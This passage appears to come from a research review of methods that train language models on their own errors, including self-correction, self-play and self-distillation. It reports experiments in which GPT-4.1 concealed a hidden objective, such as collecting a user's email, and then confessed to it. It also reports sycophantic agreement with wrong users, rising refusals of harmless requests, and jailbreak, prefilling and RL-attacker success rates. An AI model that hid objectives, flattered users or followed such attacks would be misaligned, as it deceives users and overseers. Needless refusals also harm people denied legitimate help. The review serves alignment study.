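The models could evidently fix many of these errors but did not start fixing them. Tsui also traced part of the cause to the internal activations of two of the models. He averaged the difference in activations between the two positions and subtracted it while the model processed an error in its own response. This raised Llama's recovery rate on grade-school mathematics from 1.9% to 31.4%. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work differently.

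The comparison varies two things at once: whose error it appears to be and whether the model is starting a new turn. A model replying to a user can solve the problem again from the beginning, whereas a model in the middle of a response has to interrupt itself. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate their effects.

None of the errors was, strictly speaking, the tested model's own. Tsui altered the answers to the trivial questions, GPT-4.1 wrote the errors in the grade-school problems, and the errors in the harder problems came from an existing collection of model-written solutions. He chose this design because a model may be unable to fix an error it has really made. When he showed three small models their real uncorrected errors as if a user had made them, they fixed only 4.3% to 10.8%.

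Changing the apparent author helps much less with real errors than the 64.5% figure might suggest. This matters for methods like that of *Cross-Context Review* (2026), which has a model check its work in a new session so that the work looks like someone else's. Based on Tsui's figures, the new session alone would let small models catch perhaps one in ten or twenty of the errors they had missed.

### Who wrote the corrections

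Tsui suspected that models rarely correct themselves because their training data contains few examples of self-correction. The typical response in standard fine-tuning datasets such as UltraFeedback contains no words like "wait" or "hold on", while the median response in Mixture-of-Thoughts, a collection of long reasoning traces, contains 30. He fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 of these traces, and its average blind spot fell by 76.0%, from about 90% to 22%.

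According to the review of reasoning datasets in *MiroMind-M1* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces. The Llama model therefore learned from another model's mistakes and corrections. More than 98% of the traces came from outside mathematics, although the tests were mostly mathematical. In two larger-scale examples, Llama models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 600,000 reasoning traces also had smaller blind spots than their counterparts, by 84.1% on average. Supervised training on outside text can evidently teach a habit of checking, which weakens the common claim that only reinforcement learning can do so.

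The blind spot is a ratio that compares a model's success at fixing its own errors with its success at fixing users' errors, so it also shrinks if the model gets worse at fixing users' errors. This explains a little of the improvement. On grade-school mathematics, the model's success rate after fine-tuning fell from 65.2% to 55.6% for errors in the user's message and rose from 1.9% to 36.3% for errors in its own response.

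These results can be reconciled with those of Wu and colleagues because the two experiments tested different things. The 76% reduction was for errors that someone had inserted into the model's response. Wu and colleagues' models also became good at fixing inserted errors after training on errors they had not made, but they failed on natural errors. The experiments suggest that other models' corrections can teach a model to stop and check, but that checking helps less when the model still rates its own wrong step as the most plausible. Nobody has yet reported how many of its natural errors the fine-tuned Llama model would catch.

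Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation for the blind spot. They treat an error as a small disturbance to the model's internal state and multiply the matrices that carry it from one token to the next. The product's spectral radius $\rho$, the size of its largest eigenvalue, indicates whether the disturbance grows or shrinks. They claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when $\rho \ge 1$, and that a word such as "Wait" triggers self-correction if its relative effect on the internal state is greater than $(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$.

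Petrova and Vejsiu's theory does not explain Tsui's findings. It predicts a blind spot only when $\rho \ge 1$, but the threshold is then zero or negative, so any word should remove the blind spot. They concede that the threshold is vacuous in that range, and they explain the effect of "Wait" by using $\rho = 0.95$, where their theory predicts no blind spot. Their proof treats a user's error as fixed text and a model's error as a disturbance, although Tsui inserted both as identical fixed text. They also claim to prove that supervised fine-tuning cannot teach self-correction, but the argument covers only demonstrations without errors, and the DeepSeek-R1 traces contain many errors and corrections. They give the average blind spot of four models as 64.5%, which is Tsui's figure for 14 models, but their own results for the four average about 36%.

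### Confessing to answers the model would never give

A model can also learn to admit an error without fixing it. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) introduced self-report fine-tuning, which trains a model on short conversations about facts. The model answers a question, correctly in half the conversations and incorrectly in the other half. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 770 such conversations, including the wrong answers, so the model learned both to give false answers and to admit them.

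The researchers hoped that this honesty would extend to more serious matters. In tests, a system prompt gave the model a hidden objective, such as obtaining a user's email address during a tutoring session, and told it to keep the objective secret. Interrogators later asked whether it had one. GPT-4.1 always denied it before training but nearly always admitted it afterwards, with very few false confessions. Its F1 score, which reflects both false denials and false confessions, rose from 0 to 0.98 out of a possible 1.

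The model had to be trained to produce the wrong answers as well as the confessions. When Li and colleagues showed it the same wrong answers but trained it only on the confessions, it revealed no details of its hidden objectives. They conclude that a model has to confess to "on-policy" mistakes, meaning mistakes it was trained to make.

In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li, two of whom had worked on the original method, used the term "off-policy" differently. They applied it to those wrong answers because GPT-4.1 would not ordinarily give them. The method also made the model less accurate. They expected that training GPT-4.1 to confess to its real mistakes would teach it the same honesty without teaching it new falsehoods.

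To find real mistakes, one experiment had GPT-4.1 answer each question in MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, ten times. The experiment used only the questions the model answered correctly 40% to 80% of the time. One version of the model trained on wrong answers GPT-4.1 had given, and another on wrong options it had never chosen. Both versions trained on the same questions, in the same format, with the same number of examples.

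| Measure | Trained on its own wrong answers | Trained on wrong answers it never gave |
|---|---|---|
| Confession under pressure to conceal | 5 points | 48 points |
| Errors on questions the original model had answered correctly | 11% | 48% |
| Rejects wrong answers it never gives | 89% | 89% |
| Rejects its own wrong answers | 47% | 27% |

*The first row is the confession rate after wrong answers minus the rate after right ones.*

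In the pressure test, Chaurasia and colleagues placed a right or wrong answer in the model's response and told it to argue for the answer and hide any mistake. The version trained on its own errors did no better than the original model. On the hidden-objective tests, it did much worse than the version trained on another model's errors, which had a near-perfect detection score. The researchers regard this as a negative result for their proposal and suggest using another model's errors as the safer default for this kind of honesty training.

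The improvement in accuracy was real, but its exact size is unclear. Chaurasia and colleagues give the original model's error rate on the same questions as "essentially 0%" in one place and 9% in another. They had chosen questions the model answered correctly, so the 9% may reflect chance variation when it answered them again. Training on its own errors therefore lowered the model's accuracy by between 2 and 11 percentage points, compared with about 40 or more for outside errors.

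### Why the outside answers transferred better

Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations. One is that the model may believe its own mistakes, so training it to call them false teaches it to say things it thinks are untrue. Li and colleagues had found evidence for this. They used questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually by giving the same answer. Training it to call that answer false largely removed the wider honesty, but training it to call the answer true restored much of it.

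How strongly a model believes a wrong answer does not seem to matter. Chaurasia and colleagues trained one version of the model on wrong answers it gave 13% of the time on average and another on wrong answers it gave 65% of the time, using questions of equal difficulty. The two versions did about equally well on hidden objectives, and both did much worse than the version trained on outside answers.

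However, the comparison may not have tested whether it matters that the model knows its answer is false. If the model gives a wrong answer 65% of the time, it can give the right one at most 35% of the time. The questions in the other set were equally hard, so the model probably did not know the right answer to most of those either. It would therefore rarely have known that it was saying something false in either set. It would know this if the question were easy and the answer were one it would never choose. The model also knows about a hidden objective, so learning to confess to known falsehoods may transfer to hidden objectives in a way that learning to disown honest mistakes does not.

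The model rejected wrong answers from other models 89% of the time, just as often as the other version did. Under the other explanation, that it had learned to reflexively reject only its own answers, it should have accepted them.

On that test, the version trained on its own errors rejected its own wrong answers 47% of the time, against 27% for the version trained on outside answers. This result is the most relevant to a model's own errors because only that test used mistakes GPT-4.1 would really make. The version trained on outside answers did better only on tests that placed answers in the model's response or objectives in its prompt. It would help to know how often each version rejected its own right answers, because a model that rejected more answers overall would also score well.

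Disobedience may explain some of the rest. Li and colleagues found that their training lowered GPT-4.1's compliance with system prompts from 72% to 61% when these conflicted with the user's request. They traced the drop to the false answers and thought it contributed to the confessions but wasn't the main cause. In both the pressure test and the hidden-objective tests, the instruction to keep quiet comes from the system prompt. If wrong answers from another source weaken obedience more than the model's own do, disobedience accounts for part of the gap between 48 and 5.

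All of these results come from one model, GPT-4.1, and mostly from one random seed. Chaurasia and colleagues could not examine its internal activations, because OpenAI has not released its weights. The belief comparison was small and used only one evaluation.

### Whether correcting and reporting are separate skills

Kumar and colleagues' results favour training on a model's own new errors, while Chaurasia and colleagues' favour training on errors the model would never make. Both could be right if fixing an error and reporting one are different skills. Each requires the model to notice the error, but fixing it also requires finding something better, and reporting it also requires a willingness to say so.

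Several results suggest that a model can notice or admit an error without correcting it. Qwen2.5 noticed 78% of natural multiplication errors in Wu and colleagues' experiment but fixed only about half of those it noticed. After self-report fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 confessed to its hidden objectives but went on pursuing them about as often as before. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separately measures how well models detect, locate and correct errors. It also reports that weaker models fixed their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, perhaps because the stronger model's remaining errors were harder. A fair comparison therefore has to use errors that the model can fix.

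To test whether the skills are separate, researchers could take a model with open weights and find questions that it usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong. For each question they would record one wrong answer of the model's own and one that it never gives. They would then train four copies of the model:

| | Wrong answer is the model's own | Wrong answer is one it never gives |
|---|---|---|
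| Learns to replace it with the right answer | Copy A | Copy B |
| Learns only to say that it was false | Copy C | Copy D |

Every copy would also see an equal number of right answers and learn to keep or confirm them. The training loss would exclude the wrong answers, so that no copy learned to give them. Each copy would then answer new questions, and researchers would measure how often it fixed its errors, how often it admitted them, and how often it changed or disowned a right answer. They would then repeat the measurements with each copy instructed to conceal mistakes.

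If correcting and reporting are one skill, copies A and B should admit and fix errors about as often as C and D. If a model has to train on its own errors, A should fix more of its new mistakes than B, and C should admit more of them than D. Two more copies, trained like C and D but with the wrong answers included in the loss, should also take the hidden-objective tests. If only the copy that had learned to give another model's wrong answers did well on these tests, its honesty would depend on first learning to say things it knew to be false.

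## Self-play and self-distillation: the model as its own opponent and teacher

A model can supply most of its own training data. In self-play fine-tuning, it learns to prefer the good responses it is given over those its previous version wrote. In self-distillation, it learns to match how it behaves when given a more favourable prompt. Both approaches keep the training data close to what the model currently writes. The errors they remove depend on the standard they use, which can be a fixed dataset, a judge, or the model's own answer to a better prompt.

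### Playing against the previous version

Programs such as AlphaGo Zero learned board games by playing against copies of themselves. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to text. Its method, SPIN, starts from a supervised fine-tuned model and reuses the dataset that model was fine-tuned on. It needs no preference labels or reward model.

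The game has two players. The opponent is the model from the previous round, $\pi_t$, which answers the prompts in the dataset. The main player is the new model, $\pi_\theta$, which has to tell the dataset's responses from the opponent's. It scores each response $y$ by $\lambda \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_t(y \mid x))$, so a response scores highly if the new model is more likely to write it than the old one was. The only way for the main player to improve its scores is therefore to write more like the dataset and less like its predecessor. With $y$ as the dataset's response and $y'$ as the opponent's, the loss is

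$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, the previous version as the reference policy, and the dataset's response always chosen. One round works as follows:

1. The current model answers 50,000 prompts from the dataset.
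2. Each answer becomes the rejected half of a pair, with the dataset's response as the chosen half.
3. From the second round on, the previous round's pairs join the new ones, for a total of 100,000.
4. A copy of the model trains on the pairs for two epochs.
5. The trained copy becomes the next opponent and the next reference policy.

The rejected responses in the first round would include an agreeable model's praise for the wrong answer "7 times 8 is 54." If training made such praise rarer, the rejected responses in the next round would include less of it.

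### Where the game stops

Chen and colleagues prove that the game stops when the model matches the dataset. If $\pi_t$ already equals the dataset's distribution, $y$ and $y'$ come from the same source, so for any new policy a score difference of $u$ is exactly as common as $-u$. The loss is convex, so its average over $u$ and $-u$ is at least its value at zero. The unchanged model already achieves that value, so no change can lower the loss.

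If the two distributions differ, consider a new policy that copies the dataset exactly. As $\lambda$ increases from zero, its loss starts to change at a rate of

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi_t) + \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_{\text{data}})\Big]$$

This is negative, so for a small enough $\lambda$ the copy has a lower loss than the current model, and training can reduce the loss further. The proof assumes that the model can represent the dataset's distribution.

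The theorem shows where the process would stop, but not that it gets there. Chen and colleagues also work out what one round would do if training found the exact minimum of the loss:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

This is Pan and colleagues' formula for DPO with the model's own responses as the rejected ones. When there are only two kinds of response, each round multiplies the log-odds distance between the model and the dataset by $1 - 1/\lambda$. Take a model that agrees with mistaken users 60% of the time and a dataset that does so 10% of the time. At $\lambda = 1$, the model reaches 10% in one round. At $\lambda = 5$, it falls to 47% after one round and 37% after two. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the factor is −9, so the model overshoots to almost never agreeing and then swings back to almost always agreeing.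 Chen and colleagues used 0.1 in the first three rounds and 5 in the last. Real training stops well short of the exact minimum, which is probably why their model did not swing like this.

### What self-play gained

The experiments used Zephyr-7B after supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a collection of dialogues.

| Training | Average of six benchmarks | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
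|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.1 | 43.7 | 26.8 | 60.9 | 5.94 |
| SPIN, one round | 60.8 | 49.2 | 35.1 | 60.0 | 6.46 |
| SPIN, two rounds | 62.1 | 55.2 | 35.8 | 59.3 | 6.65 |
| SPIN, three rounds | 63.0 | 54.9 | 38.1 | 59.9 | 6.78 |
| SPIN, four rounds | 63.2 | 54.9 | 39.0 | 60.0 | – |
| One more epoch of fine-tuning | 57.2 | 44.4 | 25.9 | 57.9 | – |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 61.3 | 55.2 | 33.4 | 58.5 | – |

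*MT-Bench uses a language model to grade conversations. The other columns are percentages.*

More fine-tuning on the same dataset lowered the average, while contrasting the dataset with the model's own output raised it by five points over four rounds, with more than half of the gain in the first. Training longer in the first round did not match the result of a second round, and Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the opponent has to be updated. But the second round also had twice as many pairs as the first, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of newer responses.

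Their sample responses show what happened to a few errors. The starting model wrongly said two addresses in Bonn were the same place. After one round it repeated the mistake and added a made-up explanation, and after two rounds it answered correctly. Another prompt asked how the economy of Horsham, an English town, compared with its neighbours. The dataset's response said it had no access to current data and suggested official sources. After three rounds, the model opened with a similar disclaimer but then gave precise growth forecasts anyway.

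### Why the same pairing did badly for safety

SPIN always treats a dataset response as better than the model's own, and pairs built that way gave the worst safety results in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Familiarity with the chosen responses cannot explain the difference, because in both cases the model had already trained on the dataset they came from.

A more likely explanation is that the preference labels were right more often in Chen and colleagues' data than in Wang and colleagues'. Chen and colleagues call the chosen responses human, but OpenAI's models produced the UltraChat dialogues. Those models were much stronger than a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on their output, so the dataset's response was probably better in most pairs. In Wang and colleagues' safety data, many of the rejected responses were probably sound refusals. *SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025)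 criticises SPIN for assuming that the given response is always better.

The two results may also conflict less than they seem to, because the SPIN experiments never tested harmful requests. On TruthfulQA, which both teams used, training the target model to prefer a stronger model's text to its own did well in both cases. SPIN might have failed a safety test too, since its theorem implies that a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests would end up refusing 70% if that were the refusal rate in the dataset. Self-play against a fixed dataset removes errors that are rarer in the dataset than in the model, and it can add errors that are more common in the dataset.

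### When the model writes both responses

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed dataset limits what SPIN can achieve. Other methods avoid this limit by having the current model write several responses to each prompt and a judge pick the best and worst. In iterated DPO the judge is usually a separate preference model, as in Zhang, Zhou and Cai's experiments. In self-rewarding training, the model is prompted to grade its own responses. Ko and colleagues note that this works reliably only if the model is good at following such instructions.

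Their own method scores each response by its implicit reward, meaning how much more likely training has made it, so it needs no grading prompt. Tang and colleagues' policies ranked pairs the same way. The current model writes several responses to each prompt, and those with the highest and lowest implicit rewards become the chosen and rejected responses. The method keeps the pairs with the largest gaps between the two rewards. It also drops the 30% of the original, outside pairs with the smallest gaps, so by default each round trains on 70% outside pairs and 30% of the model's own.

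The benefit was clearest for small models. With Claude 3 as the judge, TinyLlama-1.1B beat its starting version on UltraFeedback prompts 73.1% of the time after SeRA and 64.4% after repeated rounds of ordinary DPO. For Mistral-7B, the two methods were about equal across four test sets, with win rates of 84% to 89% for SeRA and 82% to 89% for DPO. When Ko and colleagues added many more of the model's own pairs, SeRA's range rose to 90% to 93%. A published SPIN model won 61% to 70% of the time but, unlike the others, had not trained on UltraFeedback.

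Much of SeRA's gain came from dropping outside pairs rather than adding the model's own. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, SeRA improved on repeated DPO by 3.1 points, and selecting outside pairs alone gave 2.4 of them. On a summarisation dataset, selection gave 1.4 of 3.1 points. This makes the result easier to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' finding that policies ranked pairs of their own responses no better than chance. A policy's implicit reward may help identify which outside labels to trust while adding little information about its own new text. Training only on self-generated pairs also did worse than training on a mixture of self-generated and outside pairs.

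All these methods can miss an error that appears in every sample. Drawing more samples helps if the error is only very common. If a model corrects mistaken users 1% of the time on every prompt, 64 samples will include at least one correction on 47% of prompts. But a model that agrees with mistaken users half the time on average might always agree on some questions and never on others. None of its pairs would then contrast agreement with correction, however many samples it drew.

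A judge that shares the error is a more serious problem, because repeated rounds can amplify a small bias. Suppose the judge prefers agreement to correction 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that is a reward advantage of $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy's odds of agreeing are about 7.4 times those of the reference policy. A model that initially agrees 20% of the time would agree 65% of the time after one round. If each later round uses the latest model as its reference, agreement would rise to 93% after the second round and 99% after the third, whereas it would stay at 65% if the original model remained the reference. This is consistent with Wolf and colleagues' finding that restarting from the original policy each round was safer than continuing from the latest one.

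A judge is most likely to share a model's errors when the judge is the model itself. To reduce this risk, Ko and colleagues average the implicit rewards from the two most recent updates. Averaging can cancel errors that vary between updates, but not an error that both contain.

### Learning from the model's answer to a cleaner prompt

Some errors depend on the prompt. A model may know that 7 times 8 is 56 and still accept 54 when a user suggests it. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, use the model's good answer to correct its bad one, so nobody has to write a correct response or label a wrong one. The model first answers a clean prompt, such as "What is 7 times 8?" The researchers then use ordinary fine-tuning to train it to give the same answer to a wrapped prompt, which adds the user's wrong suggestion or a jailbreak framing.

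They compared this with fine-tuning on stale responses, written by an older model. These can be worse than the current model's own responses, and they may follow guidelines the developer has since changed. For sycophancy, the stale responses came from GPT-3.5 Turbo. A third version used DPO to train the model to prefer its answer to the clean prompt over its answer to the wrapped one. For the test, they added wrong suggestions to questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

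| Model | Untrained | Stale answers | Own answers | Own answers, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.8% | 61.7% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 70.3% | 80.0% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 64.0% | 74.0% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 73.0% | 79.5% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 81.4% | 89.2% | 73.0% |

*How often the model avoided the wrong answer that the user suggested.*

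Fine-tuning on the model's own answers worked better than fine-tuning on the stale ones for four of the five models, and equally well for the smallest model. It also did less damage. Training on stale answers cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on unmodified MMLU questions from 90.3% to 66.4%, while training on its own answers cut it only to 89.1%. The stale answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was both a different model and a far weaker one, so the experiment does not establish which difference caused the harm.

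The DPO results suggest that a model's own responses are not always the right ones to reject. DPO worked best for Gemma 2 2B, which followed the wrong suggestion about half the time, but it made Gemini more sycophantic than before training. This may be because Gemini already resisted the suggestion most of the time. Irpan and colleagues describe removing pairs without a real failure only for the jailbreak experiments. If they kept such pairs in the sycophancy experiments, most of the answers Gemini was trained to reject were correct.

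For jailbreaks, the stale refusals came from the previous generation of the same model family, and neither source was clearly better.

| Model | Successful attacks, stale | Successful attacks, own | Harmless requests answered, stale | Harmless requests answered, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.9% | 33.7% | 81.9% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.1% | 11.0% | 69.9% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.2% | 2.9% | 87.5% | 73.1% |

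*Attacks are from the ClearHarm test set and harmless requests from WildJailbreak. Before training, 68% to 89% of attacks succeeded and the models answered 97% to 98% of the harmless requests.*

In each row, the version that blocked more attacks also refused more harmless requests. The two sources mostly led to different tradeoffs between caution and helpfulness. Irpan and colleagues suggest that the older models here were not outdated enough to do harm, but all three models scored slightly lower on MMLU with stale refusals.

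They also tried a version that uses no responses. It trains the model's internal activations on the wrapped prompt to match the original model's activations on the clean one, over the final stretch of text that the two prompts share. For the Gemma models, this reduced sycophancy about as much as training on their own answers did. It was much weaker against jailbreaks, leaving Gemini with an average attack success rate of 38.1%, compared with 5.7% after training on its own answers. At least for sycophancy, then, a model can lose some of its own errors without training on anybody's responses.

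### Sampling while the model trains

Irpan and colleagues call the model's own answers fresh because the model writes them just before training. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) calls the same data off-policy because the answers stay fixed while the model changes. The stored answers also never include the model's mistakes, since the model wrote every answer in response to a clean prompt.

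In Han and colleagues' method, the student is the model in training, and the teacher is a frozen copy of it from before training. At each step, the student answers the wrapped prompt $\tilde{x}$, with whatever mistakes it currently makes. The teacher writes nothing. It reads the clean prompt $x$ and gives the probability that it would have assigned to each token of the student's answer. The penalty on token $y_t$ is

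$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. A positive value makes the token less likely and a negative one makes it more likely. If the student gives "54" a probability of 60% after the user's suggestion and the teacher gives it 5%, the penalty is $\ln 12 \approx 2.5$. If the student gives "56" 35% and the teacher gives it 90%, the penalty is about −0.9. Averaged over the student's samples, the penalty at each position is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. Each error therefore counts in proportion to how often the student currently makes it.

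This is closer to DAgger than preference training is, because the teacher gives guidance at every point the student reaches. But the teacher also has to continue from the student's mistakes. Once the student has written "Sure, here is how", even a teacher that sees the clean prompt may keep going, given how rarely Tsui's models corrected errors in their own responses. The teacher's most useful guidance may therefore come before the mistake.

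Han and colleagues trained three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on about 14,000 pairs of prompts and tested them on 6,000 others.

| Average of three models | Untrained | Stored answers | Sampled during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the suggested wrong answer | 15.4% | 11.2% | 8.1% |
| Increase caused by the suggestion, in points | 9.7 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Chose the same answer with no suggestion | 5.7% | 5.7% | 5.7% |

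*The last row is the difference between the other two.*

Sampling answers during training removed about three-quarters of the suggestion's effect, while training on stored answers removed a little under half. Sampling alone may not explain the difference, because the two versions also used different losses. The stored version fine-tuned on complete answers from the teacher, while the sampled version compared probabilities token by token. The sampled version also drew four answers per prompt instead of one.

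For jailbreaks, the team trained models on 100 harmful requests, each written both plainly and with a fictional or role-play framing. Both methods blocked nearly all of a fixed set of new attacks. The team then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model, and gave each attacker up to 40 attempts at each of 83 harmful requests.

| Model | Training | Requests the attacker obtained | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
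|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| | Stored answers | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| | Sampled during training | 0.0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| | Stored answers | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| | Sampled during training | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
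| | Stored answers | 0.0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| | Sampled during training | 0.0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

*GPQA tests graduate-level science, MATH-500 competition mathematics and IFEval the following of precise instructions.*

The sampled version defended against more than 99% of requests on average. Han and colleagues report 87% for the stored version in their abstract, but the three results above average about 90%. The stored version's perfect defence of gpt-oss-20b is also misleading, because that model could do very little after training.

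The models lost more capability than the "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title suggests. Qwen3-8B lost about 20 points on both GPQA and MATH-500 even with sampling during training, and the other two models lost 12 to 16 points on IFEval. The stored version usually lost more, but its learning rate in these runs was ten times as high, which could account for some of the damage. The attacker started from examples in the same role-play style that the defended models had trained on, so the test is weaker evidence about other kinds of attack.

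### Stored answers, fresh answers and an outside teacher

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* uses a method called OPSA, which gives the teacher an instruction to refuse when the request is harmful and an instruction to help when it is not. The student sees neither instruction. At every position in the student's answer, OPSA compares the teacher's and student's full probability distributions for the next token, rather than only their probabilities for the token the student wrote.

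The experiments trained five reasoning models, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in three ways, all with prompts from the SafeChain dataset. The first used the dataset's stored responses from a 70-billion-parameter teacher. The second reproduced ThinkSafe, in which the model trains on its own stored refusals, and the third was OPSA.

| Training | Safety score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
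| None | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| Outside teacher, stored | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| Own responses, stored (ThinkSafe) | 85.7 | 64.8 |
| Own responses, sampled during training (OPSA) | 89.7 | 67.9 |

*Averages over the five models; higher is better. The safety score is 100 minus the mean of three rates of harmful responses and two rates of refusing harmless requests.*

Most of the safety gain over the outside teacher came from switching to the model's own stored responses. But ThinkSafe also filters its refusals with a safety classifier, so the change in who wrote the responses may not explain all of that gain. Moving from stored to fresh responses added four points and recovered most of the lost reasoning ability, but it also changed the training loss. Applying the token-by-token loss to stored responses would show how much the loss and the sampling each contribute.

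The researchers attribute OPSA's advantage to where in an answer it makes corrections. They took 500 answers an untrained model gave to harmful requests and measured how far its predictions differed from those of the teacher, which was given the refusal instruction. The difference was largest in the first ten tokens and at words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here". Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token of a refusal equal weight, whereas OPSA changes little where student and teacher already agree. The result also fits the idea that a teacher helps most before the student has committed to an answer.

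Jailbreak tests partly support this account. Prefilling attacks force the model's response to begin with a compliant phrase. Compared with ThinkSafe, OPSA lowered the success rate of these attacks for all five models, from 14.3% to 3.6% in one case and from 8.2% to 0.4% in another. But against PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps rewriting its prompt based on the target's replies, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe for three of the five models. Across all four kinds of attack and five models, OPSA had the lower average attack success rate in 13 of 20 comparisons.

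The models also became more cautious. On one set of harmless requests, they refused at most 0.5% before OPSA and 8% to 21% after.

### What the teacher already has to know

Self-distillation only works if the model behaves well under some prompt. The OPSA experiments measure this for safety with a teacher flip rate, the share of harmful requests for which adding an instruction changes the untrained model's response from unsafe to safe. With Qwen3-0.6B, one short instruction had a flip rate of 11%. After training with that instruction, the model still gave harmful responses to 73% of requests in a standard test. Training with an instruction that had a flip rate of 77.5% reduced this to 5%. Instructions had less effect on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. The strictest of the three tested had a flip rate of 54%, and 35% of the model's responses were still harmful after training.

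A high flip rate comes with more refusals of harmless requests, although the paper reports no matching increase. In its detailed results, the share of harmless requests that Qwen3-0.6B refused in one test rose from 0.3% with the weakest instruction to 23.5% with the strongest, and the other two models showed similar increases. An instruction that makes the teacher refuse almost anything gives a clear signal, but that signal doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones very well.

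The teacher's prompt can also include outside information. In another experiment, Han and colleagues gave the teacher a safety fact, such as that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, and trained the student to respond as if it had seen the fact too. Sampling during training worked better than stored answers for two of three models and equally well for the third. The test covered different subject areas from the training, so the models cannot have learned the tested facts from it. Training seems to have taught them to mention dangers they already knew about.

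These methods don't correct mistakes that the teacher also makes. In the sycophancy experiment, the models chose the same wrong answer 5.7% of the time when the user hadn't suggested it, and neither kind of training changed that rate. Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training can make a model consistently unsafe if the model behaves badly on the clean prompt. For example, a model that already answers 54 when asked for 7 times 8 would learn to give that answer more reliably, including to users who tell it the answer is 56.

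## Finding the target model's own failures by red-teaming

To train a model on its own errors, developers first have to find them. Ordinary prompts reveal the common ones, but a long test could miss an error that occurs in one conversation out of 10,000, such as a chat model accepting a false claim. Red-teaming is a search for prompts that make a particular model fail. *STAR* (2024) uses the term for any method that probes a system adversarially to learn how it can go wrong. People, another language model or the target itself may write the prompts, but the failures are the target's own because it writes the responses.

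### Ranking well and writing badly

Many tests involve no search and no writing. They give the model stored responses and check whether it ranks the better ones higher. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, separates the risk in a stored dataset from the risk that users face. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of prompts, $q$ the fixed source of the stored responses, and $\ell(x,y)$ a loss between 0 and $L_{\max}$ that measures how bad response $y$ is. The on-policy and off-policy risks are

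$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{gen}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[\ell(x,y)] \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{disc}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}[\ell(x,y)]$$

Razeghi shows that they differ by at most $2L_{\max}$ times the total variation distance between the two sources of responses. This distance is 0 when the sources behave identically and 1 when they have no responses in common.

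Suppose a user writes that 7 times 8 is 54, and the test uses two stored responses from other models.

| Response | Probability under the model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, in the model's own words | 60% | 1 |
| Correction, in the model's own words | 39.9% | 0 |
| Stored correction | 0.09% | 0 |
| Stored agreement | 0.01% | 1 |

The model assigns the stored correction nine times the probability of the stored agreement, so it ranks the pair correctly. It would score 100% on a test of such pairs. Yet its on-policy risk is 60%, because it agrees with the user 60% of the time. Tang and colleagues' offline policies similarly ranked responses better than the online policies but wrote worse ones.

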